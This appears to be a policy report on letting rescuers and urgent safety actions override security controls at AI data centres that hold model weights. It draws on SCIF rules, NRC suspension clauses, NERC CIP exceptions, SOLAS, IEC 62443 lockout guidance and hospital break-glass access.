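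In the technician's hall, this rule would let paramedics enter while her colleague was still giving CPR, and let firefighters split up to search even though he could follow only one of them. The SL5 draft would allow neither, because it requires a continuous escort. The SCIF rule also covers equipment, which appears to include firefighters' radios. ICS 705-1 otherwise bars radio transmitters from a SCIF until a competent authority judges the risk to be low and the accrediting official, who approves the room for secret work, agrees.

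The rule does not define emergency personnel, specify how a guard should tell a paramedic from an impostor, or specify who decides when an escort has become impractical. Each SCIF must address these matters in its own emergency plan, which its security officer writes and the accrediting official approves. The plan must cover fire, natural disaster, civil unrest, failure of the intrusion alarms, the admission of emergency personnel, evacuation, and the protection of occupants and classified information. Everyone who works in the SCIF has to know the plan. Security officers review it at least once a year, and drills take place at least as often.

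Drills matter because a guard who turns away people without badges every day may do the same in an emergency. ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances, describes an incident in which guards kept first responders from a man having a heart attack inside a SCIF because they saw no badges. The article is by a retired counterintelligence officer, but it gives no place, date or source, so it is weak evidence that the incident happened as described and no evidence of how often such incidents occur. If it did happen under the current rule, the guards broke that rule, and better drills might have helped more than changing it.

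In another case from the same article, police locked down a building during a hoax bomb alert and refused to let in one of the company's own security managers, despite his badge and his pleas. A plan that relies on a particular person to meet and escort the fire crew will fail if that person is stuck outside a police cordon. ClearanceJobs recommends that SCIF managers meet local responders beforehand, invite them to tour the facility, and agree with building security on who will meet them at the entrance. A tour of an AI company's facility would reveal some of the layout that data-centre operators prefer to hide, but the company would know who was seeing it and could choose when.

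### How many escorts would a large fire need?

The phrase "to the degree practical" probably matters most in a large fire. More than 200 firefighters worked for 22 hours on the 2025 battery fire at South Korea's data centre in Daejeon. Even with one escort for every ten firefighters, a site would need 20 cleared people at a time who were fit to stand near a battery fire, and probably two or three shifts of them. Few AI companies could supply that many at night. Under a strict escort rule, the officer in charge would have to break the rule or send most of the crew away.

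The Daejeon fire is less useful as evidence that security delays rescue, because thermal runaway alone can account for a long fire. Its 22-hour duration does not show that access controls, or a wish to spare the servers, delayed anyone. The same caution applies to Hamlet, where locked doors kept people in but the U.S. Fire Administration attributes the delay in search and rescue to heavy smoke and heat.

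Daejeon also shows a limit of the SCIF comparison. A SCIF can be a single office, which a crew might clear in minutes, and its secrets are often papers that staff can lock in a safe before the crew arrives. A data hall may need hundreds of visitors over a day, all walking among machines that staff cannot lock away. An operator can prepare by dividing the site into fire compartments, so that a fire in the battery room does not force it to open the hall that holds the weights. During a fire, the most practical escort may be a guard at each door between compartments, who watches where crews go without following them into the smoke.

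### When staff may leave secrets unsecured

Security rules can also conflict with the safety of people who are escaping. The GCSB's New Zealand security manual requires staff to secure classified information before they leave, because an attacker could take advantage of the empty building, for instance by using a computer that someone left logged in.

Under the manual, staff may leave without securing the material if it is "immediately obvious" that securing it would cause or worsen serious injury or loss of life. Wardens or the staff themselves can make that judgement, so nobody has to call a security manager first. Staff must tell the chief warden or floor warden as soon as possible that the material is unsecured, and someone should secure the site once it is safe.

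The word "obvious" is the weak point, because someone who smells smoke but cannot see a fire may not think the danger obvious, and could spend a minute locking cabinets. At Hamlet, smoke filled much of the plant in less than two minutes. An emergency plan from Joint Base San Antonio (2024), a US military base in Texas, has a simpler rule that staff must never endanger life or personnel safety to carry out the plan. This rule covers probable danger too, and it applies to every task on the list, including securing or destroying classified material. It could also lead people to abandon secrets because of a false alarm. For a fire, the base's wording still seems better, because the operator can search the building after a false alarm, whereas delay in a real fire could kill someone.

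The base's plan also links getting out with getting rescuers in. Staff are to go to the entrance that gives responders the best access, wait there and direct them to the emergency. The plan is meant for several people, but if only a few are present, they combine the tasks. In the technician's case, her colleague would have to raise the alarm, cut the current, try to revive her and meet the fire crew. The guard could meet the crew instead if he knew the way to the hall.

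An AI company would have to adapt these evacuation rules. Staff cannot put a rack of servers in a safe, so they would secure the hall mostly by logging off and letting the door latch behind them. If the doors close by themselves and the workstations lock automatically when people walk away, anyone fleeing has almost nothing to do. The company then rarely has to ask staff to balance their own safety against the security of the model weights.

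### What binds a private AI company

A private AI company in the United States has to follow workplace exit law, even in a building that holds model weights, along with whichever building and fire codes its state or city has adopted. These codes vary, so two buildings with the same design may need different door hardware in different states. Federal agencies must also comply with OSHA's rules, according to CISA's *Occupant Emergency Programs* (2024), guidance for non-military government buildings. A company would find it hard to argue that its secrets need more protection from the exit rules than the government's do.

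Exit law does much less for rescuers than for people inside. OSHA and the model codes allow an operator to lock the outside of an exit door, so a door that meets all their exit requirements may still keep a paramedic out. Fire codes partly address this. The International Fire Code, for example, authorises the local fire official to require a key box, a small safe on the outside of a building that holds keys for the fire department. A key to the building does not necessarily open an inner hall that needs two badges, so the company and the fire service have to agree in advance how rescuers will get into it.

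The SCIF rule on admitting responders would settle whether a secure building must let rescuers in, but the standard that contains it, ICS 705-1, applies to the US intelligence community. It covers a private company only if the company runs an accredited SCIF for the government, as some contractors do, and then only for that SCIF. The company can voluntarily adopt the rule elsewhere, just as the SL5 draft invites it to adopt parts of the SCIF specifications.

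A company that adopts only parts of the document should check that they cover emergencies. The specifications for walls, doors and locks are in the chapters on construction, while the rules on admitting emergency crews, writing an emergency plan and holding annual drills are in a later chapter on management. A company that copied only the construction chapters would build a hall as hard to enter as a SCIF, without the rule that emergency crews must be let in.

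## Who may suspend security measures in an emergency, and on what test?

At a US nuclear power plant, a senior reactor operator can suspend security measures in an emergency, but the head of security cannot do so alone. On a ship, the master decides, and a North American electricity company names its own decision-maker. These rules go further than the one that requires SCIF staff to admit fire crews, because they can also cover patrols, searches or training requirements. An AI company that wants a similar rule has to choose both the test and who applies it.

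### The emergency test at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor owners to protect their plants against sabotage with barriers, armed guards, searches and lists of who may enter. Paragraph (p) of its main security regulation, 10 CFR 73.55, sets out when an owner may suspend those measures. It builds on 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), a rule for all emergencies that the NRC published in 1983 so that owners could take reasonable action that their licences would otherwise forbid. In 1986 the NRC explicitly extended this permission to security measures, according to its *NextEra Energy Duane Arnold, LLC; Duane Arnold Energy Center* (2019).

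Suppose a fire has damaged a pump that cools the reactor, and operators have to reach a backup valve, but searches and badge checks would delay them by ten minutes. Under current federal regulations (eCFR), they may skip the checks only if doing so is immediately needed to protect public health and safety. If the reactor will stay cool for another hour, the ten-minute delay endangers nobody, so the checks stay in force.

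The operators must also consider whether they could adequately protect the public without breaking any rule, perhaps by opening a different valve from the control room. They may suspend security measures only if no such alternative is "immediately apparent". Under that wording, they seem not to have to work through every possibility while the reactor heats up. If an engineer thought of a better option the next morning, the suspension would probably still have been proper.

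A licensed senior operator must approve the suspension before anyone acts on it. Senior operators hold an NRC licence to work a reactor's controls and direct other operators. Since March 2026, a "generally licensed reactor operator", a category in the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, may also give this approval. The approval can cover any measure in the security regulation, including searches, patrols and escort requirements.

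The plant must restore the suspended measures as soon as conditions permit. It must also telephone the NRC within four hours, under eCFR's *Notification of physical security events*, and follow up in writing. The NRC sets the same limit for reporting that an unauthorised person has entered a protected area, but plants must report an attack within 15 minutes. Plants had one hour for every physical security notice until the NRC introduced graded deadlines in its *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023).

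### A burned worker may not meet the test

If the technician from the AI data hall had been burned in a locked room at a nuclear plant, the emergency clause might not help her. She would need help immediately, but the clause protects *public* health and safety, and one injured employee behind two locked doors does not obviously endanger the public. A senior operator might argue that employees are members of the public too, but would have to make that argument while she waited for help.

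She might not have to wait, because other parts of the NRC regulation cover rescue. NRC's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* requires plants to design access controls that let authorised people in and out rapidly in an emergency. Plants must also have security procedures that give authorised emergency personnel prompt access to affected areas. Locks on emergency exits must let people leave quickly but still keep outsiders out.

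A rescue under these procedures does not require anyone to suspend security measures. The guards who open the door are following the security rules, so nobody has to find a senior operator, judge whether the public is in danger or justify a departure from the licence. These procedures are a better model for the technician's case than the emergency clause. An AI company can write fast entry for rescuers into its ordinary procedures and keep suspension for events that those procedures do not cover.

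The regulation still leaves each plant to settle some details in its own procedures. It requires prompt access only for "authorized" emergency personnel, and it separately requires an escort for every visitor at all times. If a plant's procedures covered its own fire brigade but not the county ambulance service, a guard might not know which rule applied to the paramedics.

### The severe-weather clause protects guards

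The other clause in paragraph (p) covers severe weather, and it does protect individual workers, but only security staff. A plant may suspend the affected measures when this is immediately needed to protect the personal health and safety of its security force and no adequate permitted alternative is apparent. When a hurricane approaches, for example, the plant could bring guards in from exposed posts, even though this might make the plant slightly easier to attack and would not benefit the public.

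A senior operator or generally licensed reactor operator again approves the suspension beforehand, but with input from the security supervisor or manager. The supervisor knows which posts are exposed and what the plant loses by emptying them. The emergency clause does not require this input, perhaps because a reactor accident could leave no time for it.

A plausible reason for singling out guards is that the security rules put them in danger. A maintenance worker can come indoors when the wind rises, but a guard has orders to stay at the post. By the same reasoning, an AI company's clause should cover anyone whom a security control puts or keeps in danger. That would include the technician, because the two-badge door separates her from her colleague.

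### When the authorised person no longer works there

Once a reactor has closed permanently and its fuel has been removed, it no longer needs licensed senior operators. Certified fuel handlers supervise the storage and cooling of the used fuel instead. They have no individual NRC licence but have qualified through an NRC-approved training programme.

In 1996 the NRC amended its general emergency rule so that a fuel handler at a closed reactor could approve departures from the licence. It did not make the matching change to the security regulation, and it did not discuss fuel handlers when it rewrote that regulation in 2009. A fuel handler could therefore approve an emergency departure from the operating limits but not the suspension of a guard patrol.

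Owners had to ask for exemptions one plant at a time. The NRC granted one in 2016 for the James A. FitzPatrick plant in New York, which its owner, Entergy, was preparing to close. A new owner then kept the reactor running, so the fuel handlers never needed the authority.

NextEra, the owner of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, asked for the same exemption in February 2019 and received it that November, about a year before it planned to shut the reactor. The exemption allowed either a senior operator or a fuel handler to approve a suspension once NextEra had closed the plant and removed its fuel. The NRC reasoned that a fuel handler with approved training would know enough about operations and safety to make the decision. It also noted that without the exemption NextEra would have had to keep a senior operator available solely to approve suspensions.

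The exemption changed only who could decide. The fuel handler still had to apply the same tests as a senior operator, restore the measures just as promptly and, in severe weather, hear from the security supervisor. The NRC based the authority on the knowledge needed to manage the remaining hazard, and a person can look after a pool of used fuel without understanding a running reactor.

The mismatch remained after both exemptions. In Federal Register (2022), the NRC proposed letting fuel handlers at all closed reactors approve suspensions, and its commissioners were still considering a final rule in June 2026. An AI company could create a similar mismatch much faster, for example by reorganising its night shift and abolishing a post that its emergency plan still names, so someone should check the plan whenever staffing changes.

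### Finding conflicts before an emergency

Another NRC regulation, 10 CFR 73.58, is meant to make suspensions unnecessary. Before changing an operating plant's equipment, working conditions or security, the owner must assess whether the change could harm safety or security, including the site's emergency plan, and manage any such effect. For example, a new security fence might block a fire engine's route to the reactor building, and repair scaffolding might give an intruder a way over a wall.

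The regulation covers both planned and unplanned work, such as maintenance, changes to procedures, new restrictions on access and changes in what security staff do. When the owner finds a possible conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take steps to preserve both safety and security. The security regulation also requires plants to coordinate their security plans with their other plans so that the plans do not conflict in normal or emergency conditions, and to audit this work as part of a security review at least every 24 months.

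An AI company that followed the same procedure would probably have spotted the technician's problem during planning. Someone would have had to ask what happens if one of the two badge holders is hurt, first when the company introduced the two-badge door and again when it scheduled a night shift with only two authorised people. The company might then have added a third badge holder to each shift or kept a sealed override key at the guard desk, both of which are small burdens compared with a delayed rescue.

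This kind of assessment covers only the conflicts that someone thinks of, and it depends on the company reviewing small changes as well as large ones. A propped-open door or a colleague stepping out for a break would not trigger a review. The company therefore still needs a rule for suspending security measures in an emergency.

### What the June 2026 proposal would change

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of its security rules, after a May 2025 executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The agency estimates that the changes would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. In an NRC statement, chairman Ho Nieh said the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed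 Changes* (2026) that the rewrite would let plant owners dramatically weaken their defences against terrorist attack.

The suspension clause would be almost unchanged, with the same tests, approving operators, duty to restore security measures and four-hour notice. The main difference is that in severe weather, a plant could suspend "any" security measures instead of only the "affected" ones. This probably matters little, since the suspension would still have to be needed for the guards' safety.

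The rules around the clause would change more. The NRC would remove 73.58 but keep its central duty, to assess and manage conflicts before making changes, as one sentence in the main security regulation. It would drop the list of changes to assess and the explicit duty to tell the appropriate staff about a conflict and act on it, details it considers better suited to guidance. But the same proposal would add a duty to communicate and respond to conflicts at sites that hold nuclear material of moderate strategic significance, so the NRC evidently still thinks the duty belongs in some rules.

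Plants must now have procedures that give authorised emergency personnel prompt access. The proposal would remove that guarantee. Plants would still have to design for rapid entry and exit by authorised people, but in urgent circumstances they "can permit access" under the rules for visitors and escorts. Those rules would require each visitor to show government-issued photo identification, which, taken literally, means a guard would have to check a paramedic's ID before opening the door. The proposal would also drop the explicit requirement to escort visitors at all times and let each plant set its own procedures and visitor-to-escort ratios, which could make it easier to admit a large crew.

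Plants must currently keep someone on site at all times with authority to direct the security force. The proposal would also let them use technology instead, without asking the NRC first, if they documented why it worked. The security supervisor whose input the severe-weather clause requires might then have to give it by phone during a storm.

The proposal is not yet in force. Comments closed on 27 July 2026, and as of 1 September the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 12 January 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that in October the NRC finalised a separate rule on reusing government test data and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since the executive order. Plants that already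 comply with the current security regulation would not have to change anything, so many could keep their present rescue procedures after a final rule.

### The power grid's listed circumstances

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the companies that run the high-voltage grid. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards protect the computers that control the grid, so they are closer to an AI company's concerns than reactor rules. Some of their requirements do not apply during a "CIP Exceptional Circumstance".

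NERC defines the term with a list. The circumstance must involve, or threaten to involve, at least one of these conditions or something similar, and must affect safety or the reliability of the grid:

- a risk of injury or death
- a natural disaster
- civil unrest
- an existing or imminent failure of hardware, software or equipment
- a cyber security incident that requires emergency assistance
- a response by emergency services
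- the use of a mutual assistance agreement, under which companies lend each other crews
- a large-scale shortage of available staff

The technician's injury would meet this definition without anyone having to decide whether she counted as part of the public. The fire crew's arrival would also qualify on its own. A company can act on a threat as well, so her colleague could rely on the definition when he saw smoke, before he knew she was hurt.

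The exception applies only to requirements whose text includes it, and all others stay in force, even during a fire. Under the exception, a company may let visitors move through a protected area without a continuous escort and without logging their names and times. It may also give people access before they have completed security training and without the usual need-based authorisation, so borrowed repair crews could start work the same day after a hurricane. The exception also covers some technical duties, including how long a company keeps certain security logs.

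The standards don't specify who declares the circumstance. Each company must have a written policy on declaring and responding to one, and a designated senior manager must approve the policy at least every 15 months. The policy could give the power to a control-room supervisor or only to a vice-president. Requiring a vice-president's approval could undo the benefit of the broad definition, because the colleague would have to wait for the vice-president to call back.

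The standards do not require a company to notify NERC each time it declares an exceptional circumstance, or to record the declaration in a particular form. Other rules may require it to report the underlying event, such as a cyber attack. In practice, the company needs a dated record of what happened and which requirements it relaxed, so that it can explain to an auditor why, for example, a visitor had no escort.

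The definition's breadth is also its weakness, because equipment fails and staff fall ill often enough that a careless company could find an exceptional circumstance most weeks. Unlike the NRC's test, the definition applies even if the company could have coped while following the normal rule. This helps when someone is injured, because people act faster when they do not have to consider alternatives, but in a staff shortage it could let a company routinely use the emergency exception to avoid background work.

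### The ship's master

Ships have the most direct precedence rule of the three. Under regulation XI-2/8 in the security chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), if the master judges that safety and security requirements conflict while the ship is operating, the master must follow the requirements needed to keep the ship safe.

For instance, a crew in port might lock the doors to the deck to keep stowaways out, but the engine-room staff would need them to escape a fire. The master would have to unlock the doors. The master could then take temporary security measures, such as posting a sailor at each door. These measures should match the current level of threat as closely as possible. The master must immediately inform the government whose flag the ship flies and, where appropriate, the government of the port.

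SOLAS then requires the flag state to make sure that someone resolves the conflict and that it is less likely to recur, so the authorities must deal with the reason the door was a problem. The NRC requires a plant to restore its suspended measures, which could leave the same door locked in the same way when the next emergency happens.

Under SOLAS, neither the shipping company nor the firm that has chartered the ship may also prevent the master from making a decision that, in the master's professional judgment, is necessary for safety or security. Without that protection, a master might hesitate to delay sailing to fix a blocked exit, because the delay may cost the owner a great deal of money. The master can also refuse to let someone aboard on security grounds.

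The regulation refers to the safety of the *ship*, so it is somewhat unclear whether it covers a single injured sailor whose condition does not threaten the vessel. There is less doubt than at a nuclear plant, because the master only has to find a conflict with a safety requirement, and many safety requirements exist to protect individual crew members.

### How the three rules compare

| | US nuclear plants | North American grid | Ships |
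|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Immediate need to protect the public, or security staff in severe weather, with no adequate permitted alternative apparent | A listed or similar condition that affects safety or grid reliability | A conflict between safety and security requirements |
| **Decision-maker** | Licensed senior operator or generally licensed reactor operator | Whoever the company's policy names | The master |
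| **Scope** | Any security measure in an emergency; affected measures in severe weather | Only requirements that contain the exception | Security requirements that conflict with the ship's safety |
| **Reporting** | NRC within four hours, then in writing | No separate notice of the declaration; the company keeps its own evidence | Flag state immediately, and port state where appropriate |
| **End point** | As soon as conditions permit | No fixed limit; the exception lasts as long as the circumstance | Flag state must ensure that someone resolves the conflict |

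The rules show what regulators considered workable, but not how well people apply them in an emergency. The nuclear and shipping rules at least require a report after each suspension, so a regulator could find out whether operators suspend security measures too readily or too late. When a grid company declares an exceptional circumstance, people outside the company might never find out.

Restoring security after an emergency also achieves less at an AI company than at a nuclear plant. If a nuclear plant suspends its searches for an hour and nobody tampers with anything, it is as secure afterwards as before. But a thief who copies model weights during that hour still has them after the guards return. This is a reason to prefer the grid's approach to scope. An AI company could list the controls that lapse in an emergency, such as escorts and visitor logs, and keep the controls on copying weights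 in force, since nobody needs to copy weights to rescue an injured person.

### Who could decide at an AI company?

The closest counterpart to a senior reactor operator is probably the shift manager who runs the data centre's power, cooling and fire systems. That person knows whether a cabinet is live, where the batteries are and whether gas has filled the hall. A chief information security officer has more authority over the model weights but is likely to be asleep at home, and may never have worked near high-voltage equipment. An on-call model engineer may understand the model well but know nothing about the building.

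The comparison is weaker on training. The NRC licenses senior operators and approves the programmes that train fuel handlers, but nobody licenses a data-centre shift manager to weigh an injury against the theft of model weights. A senior operator's expertise also covers safety and security, since at a reactor both aim to prevent a release of radiation. At an AI company, the harm from stolen weights could happen months later and far away, and a shift manager's knowledge of electrical equipment doesn't help to estimate it.

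The severe-weather clause suggests letting the shift manager decide, with input from the security shift leader, who knows which alarms are active and whether anything about the emergency looks staged. The security leader would have no veto, because someone whose job is to prevent theft has a reason to keep the door shut. The shift manager is biased towards keeping the servers running, but that matters more when deciding whether to shut off power than whether to let a paramedic in. The company would have to train both people together on the hazards in each room and what each lock protects.

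Many AI companies also rent space or computing power in buildings that other firms run. The building's shift manager may then work for the landlord, while the tenant owns the locks on the hall. A contract would have to give the manager authority over those locks in an emergency. It should also protect the manager from retaliation by the tenant, as SOLAS protects a ship's master from the charterer. Without that protection, a manager who opened the hall for what turned out to be a minor burn might expect the landlord to lose the tenant's business.

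### If the decision-maker cannot be reached

The NRC's suspension clause has no fallback for a missing senior operator. A running plant has little need for one, because separate staffing rules require a senior operator on site whenever there is fuel in a reactor. A ship always has someone in command, and if the master is incapacitated, the next officer takes over. Both rules rely on the organisation to keep the post filled.

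An AI company could meet the same standard by keeping a trained decision-maker on site around the clock, though this costs several salaries per site. Naming an executive in the plan is cheaper but much less reliable. If the technician's heart has stopped, her colleague has perhaps four minutes to help her. If he spends one minute finding the executive's number and two more waiting for an answer, most of that time is gone before anyone opens the door.

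A line of succession helps if the plan also limits how long each step may take. For example, the colleague could call the shift manager, then the security leader if nobody answered within 30 seconds, and then act on his own judgement after another 30. He has to be allowed to proceed when a deadline passes, because if silence meant refusal, a dead phone battery would have the same effect as a decision to leave her there. This fallback makes it easier to exploit a staged emergency, which is a reason to limit it to opening the door and to alert the guards automatically whenever anyone uses it.

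The company can avoid the problem for the most urgent acts by requiring no approval. The NRC's current rules on prompt access work this way, as does any exit that opens from the inside. If the procedures already allowed one badge holder to enter whenever someone inside was hurt, the colleague would need a decision-maker only for later decisions, such as whether to let 40 firefighters move through the building without escorts. That decision can usually wait until the shift manager is reached by phone.

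## How do industrial plants and hospitals keep a login from delaying urgent action?

Industrial security standards advise plants not to let a login delay an urgent action. Hospitals more often let staff override the login and explain why afterwards. An AI company may need both methods. In the technician's case, her colleague must cut the current to the faulty cabinet before touching her, and the power controls may require a password.

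### Functions that security must not block

IEC 62443 is a series of International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) security standards for industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that run machinery in places such as refineries and waterworks. Part 3-3, *Industrial communication networks* (2013), sets requirements for whole control systems. Its clause 4.2 is titled "Support of essential functions".

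The International Society of Automation's edition of part 4-2, which covers individual components, defines an essential function as one that a plant needs to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of its equipment (ISA, 2018). Essential functions include safety instrumented functions, which are automatic protective actions such as closing a fuel valve when a furnace overheats. They also include ordinary control of the equipment and an operator's ability to see what the equipment is doing and adjust it.

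Under clause 4.2, security measures should not take away any of these functions. After assessing the risk, a plant may accept a measure that could halt production, but not one that removes protection and could injure people or damage the environment.

Under the clause, an account used for an essential function must not lock, even temporarily. The system may record a control-room operator's actions so that she cannot later deny them, but recording must not significantly slow the system's response. A login also must not prevent anyone from starting a safety instrumented function.

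The introduction to part 3-3, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks*, explains why plants need such rules. Office security measures, as companies often install them, can disable essential functions and even emergency procedures. Office security mainly protects information, whereas a plant also has to keep equipment running and respond within seconds.

An AI company keeps both information, such as model weights, and equipment, such as circuit breakers, cooling pumps and robot arms, in one building. A security team with a background in office computing might apply the same login rules to all of them. The company could instead draw up its own list of essential functions. The list would include cutting power to a cabinet and holding back fire-suppression gas while someone is still in the hall, but not copying weights.

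Someone also has to trace which accounts those functions depend on. PLCnext's *Security from the operator's view*, a help page for an industrial automation platform, summarises a draft of part 2-1, the part for companies that run plants. The draft calls for a risk assessment that identifies the essential operations, the software they need and the user accounts involved, so that the plant can stop those accounts from being disabled automatically. At an AI company, the assessment might show that the power controls use the same login server as the office email. If the electrical fault that burned the technician also took down that server, her colleague couldn't log in to the power controls even with the correct password.

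### Why lock an account at all?

Lockout stops an attacker from trying thousands of passwords. ISA requires any component with a login to be able to limit consecutive failed attempts, then refuse access for a set period or until an administrator unlocks the account. This requirement applies at all four ISA security levels, which rise from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled, well-funded attackers.

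As an exception, the accompanying guidance advises against automatic lockout on operator workstations where an emergency would need an immediate response. PLCnext gives the same warning about blocking a user after repeated wrong passwords.

Lockout can also help an attacker. Anyone who knows an operator's username can lock the account by repeatedly entering wrong passwords, and could lock out a whole shift this way just before interfering with the equipment. ISA recognises this denial-of-service risk.

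Removing lockout everywhere would let remote attackers keep guessing passwords. MITRE's *Account Use Policies* (2019), guidance from a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, recommends considering how lockout settings affect equipment that matters for safety and availability. A plant could lock accounts after failed remote logins but never lock the control room console, since an attacker would first have to get into the room.

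Product requirements sometimes omit this distinction. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP) is an open-source software project unrelated to the power grid's CIP standards. Under its summary of the login requirement, an account must lock after too many failed attempts, either for a time or until an administrator intervenes. A developer who worked only from that summary could build a compliant lockout without learning that some consoles should not have one.

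### A locked account while pressure rises

Suppose a control-room operator at a chemical plant sees that the pressure in a vessel is 11 bar and rising by half a bar a minute. At 16 bar, ten minutes from now, an automatic system will shut the process down. Opening a cooling valve will stop the rise, but the cooling takes four minutes to work, so she has to open the valve within six minutes.

She changed her password that morning and types the old one three times. In a plant with office-style rules, the console locks and she has to request a reset. The help desk answers after five minutes and takes another three to check her identity and issue a new password. By then the pressure is 15 bar. She opens the valve, but the pressure reaches 16 bar two minutes later, before the cooling can take effect.

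A plant that followed clause 4.2 would keep the cooling valve and the shutdown command available at the staffed console, even if the operator's account were locked. She would open the valve within a minute, at 11.5 bar, and the pressure would peak at no more than 13.5 bar. Her account could stay locked for everything else, such as changing the vessel's normal pressure setting or installing software, until the help desk resolved the problem.

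The locked account would probably not cause an explosion by itself. The automatic shutdown should trigger at 16 bar without a login, and such vessels normally also have a mechanical relief valve. But the lockout has removed one layer of protection, and people could be hurt if the others failed. Even a successful shutdown costs money, and restarting the plant can be hazardous.

One risk is that anyone in the control room could now open the valve or shut down the process. ISA allows a plant to make up for a missing technical control with another kind of protection, and its examples include a guarded control room that only a known group of people can enter. It also accepts shared logins at its lowest security level. The record might then show that someone at console 3 opened the valve at 02:14 but not who, though the door's badge log would narrow it down to the people on shift.

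Logging can also delay urgent action. If the disk that holds the log fills up, a badly designed system might refuse every command until someone frees up space. ISA requires components to be able to protect essential functions when logging fails, so a valve should still open even if nobody can later prove who opened it.

### What an override can and cannot fix

Other provisions in part 4-2 offer ways round a login, but not all of them would help the operator with the locked account.

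ISA requires a supervisor override at its two highest security levels. For a set time or sequence of events, the override lets an operator who is already logged in do something her account normally forbids, without logging out and waiting for someone with more authority to log in. This would help if her account lacked permission to open the cooling valve, but it may not help someone who cannot log in at all.

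ISA also defines a "firecall", a form of break-glass access that generally relies on a one-time username or password. A firecall could get the operator back in if she can reach that password faster than the help desk can reset her own. A sealed envelope beside the console might take 30 seconds to open and use, but one in the site manager's safe could take longer than the pressure allows.

Requiring a second person's approval causes a similar delay. At its highest level, ISA requires components to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process, such as changing a critical setting. Its guidance rules out dual approval where safety needs an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown. In a caution that the SL5 draft reproduces, NIST only asks organisations to consider the risk of waiting for two approvals. An AI company could adopt ISA's firmer wording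 for its circuit breakers straight away, though halting a model also raises questions about who should be able to do it.

The advice on operator workstations, local emergency actions and dual approval is weaker than the requirement to support lockout, because it appears in notes and guidance that mostly use "should", while the lockout requirement uses "shall". Part 4-2 requires components to follow clause 4 of part 3-3, so the principle is still binding on a company that adopts the standard. But an auditor with a checklist may find it easier to confirm that lockout works than to judge whether it would delay someone in an emergency.

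### The European draft of 2026

CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, has drafted an amendment that would change how part 4-2 treats this problem in Europe. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) is meant to align the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. National committees had until 5 June 2026 to comment. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019) gives August 2027 as the publication date.

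The 2018 text requires every component to follow the rules on essential functions. The draft limits this requirement to components that the supplier intends to become part of a larger system. Most industrial controllers become part of one, so the change may have little effect in an ordinary plant. It could matter more for a self-contained machine, such as a laboratory furnace with its own control panel, because the supplier could argue that the requirement does not apply.

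ISA advises that logging in should not hamper fast, local emergency actions. The CENELEC draft drops that sentence from the section on human users and instead explains that, where physical barriers control who gets in, an authorised person can switch off the login to support critical operations.

This idea is useful for an AI company, but it weakens security during a fire. Everyone in the technician's hall has already passed through two doors with two badges, so a power panel inside it arguably needs no password. In a fire, however, the doors open to people nobody has vetted, who can then use the panel too. The company could limit the damage by allowing only protective actions, such as cutting the current, without a login.

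Where the draft covers logins between devices, it still protects local emergency actions, but with weaker wording. Under the 2018 text, authentication should not "hamper" these actions, while under CENELEC's wording it must not "prevent" them. An eight-minute password reset hampers an operator who has six minutes to act, but a supplier could argue that it doesn't prevent her from acting, since she eventually gets in.

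The draft's new criteria for evaluating products could widen the gap between what the guidance recommends and what anyone tests. For human logins, an evaluator checks that the component authenticates people on each interface they can use, but the criteria for that requirement do not include timing an emergency action. A company buying equipment for an AI facility could run that test itself by deliberately locking an account and timing how long someone takes to stop the machine.

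### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals need to keep a login on patient records because the records are confidential and thousands of employees use the same system. But a doctor treating an unconscious patient may need to know immediately about an allergy or a blood-thinning drug.

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals and other covered organisations to establish procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, and to use them as needed (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii)). Organisations cannot opt out of this requirement by arguing that it is unsuitable for them, as they can with some of the rule's other provisions.

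The provision does not define an emergency or prescribe a method. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the example of a disaster that damages the power supply, so a hospital might plan for a backup copy of its records that staff can read when the main system is down. When a doctor instead lacks permission to open a patient's record, hospitals commonly use break-glass access.

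Suppose a patient from the psychiatric ward collapses and arrives in the emergency department. The doctor searches for his name, and the system warns her that she isn't authorised to see the record. She can continue by choosing a reason from a list or typing one, and some systems also require her to re-enter her password. The record opens within seconds. The system logs her name, the time and the reason, and may alert the hospital's privacy staff, who can ask her about it later.

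Hospitals review emergency access afterward instead of checking it beforehand. This suits them because a wrongful look at a record, though harmful, is seldom as bad as a death from a missed allergy, and because staff who know that someone will review the log have a reason not to misuse the access. A thief who copied model weights through an emergency account might not care about a review the next morning, so reviewing access afterward protects an AI company's weights much less than it protects its power controls.

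In January 2025, HHS proposed a broad revision of the Security Rule that would require multi-factor authentication in most cases and make organisations suspend access after a set number of failed logins. Organisations could skip multi-factor authentication when an emergency made it infeasible, if they used other suitable protections under their emergency procedures. Hospitals would have to make sure the lockouts did not cause the kind of delay that clause 4.2 is meant to prevent. The existing rule on emergency access applies until a final rule replaces it.

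### When half the records need an exception

Reviewing emergency access works only if there is not too much of it to review. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg tested this in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), using a month of logs from a record system shared by eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff could open some records through their normal role and give themselves access to others by stating a reason.

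That month, staff used the exception to open the records of 54% of about 99,000 patients. Of roughly 12,000 users, 43% used it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this use was too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional.

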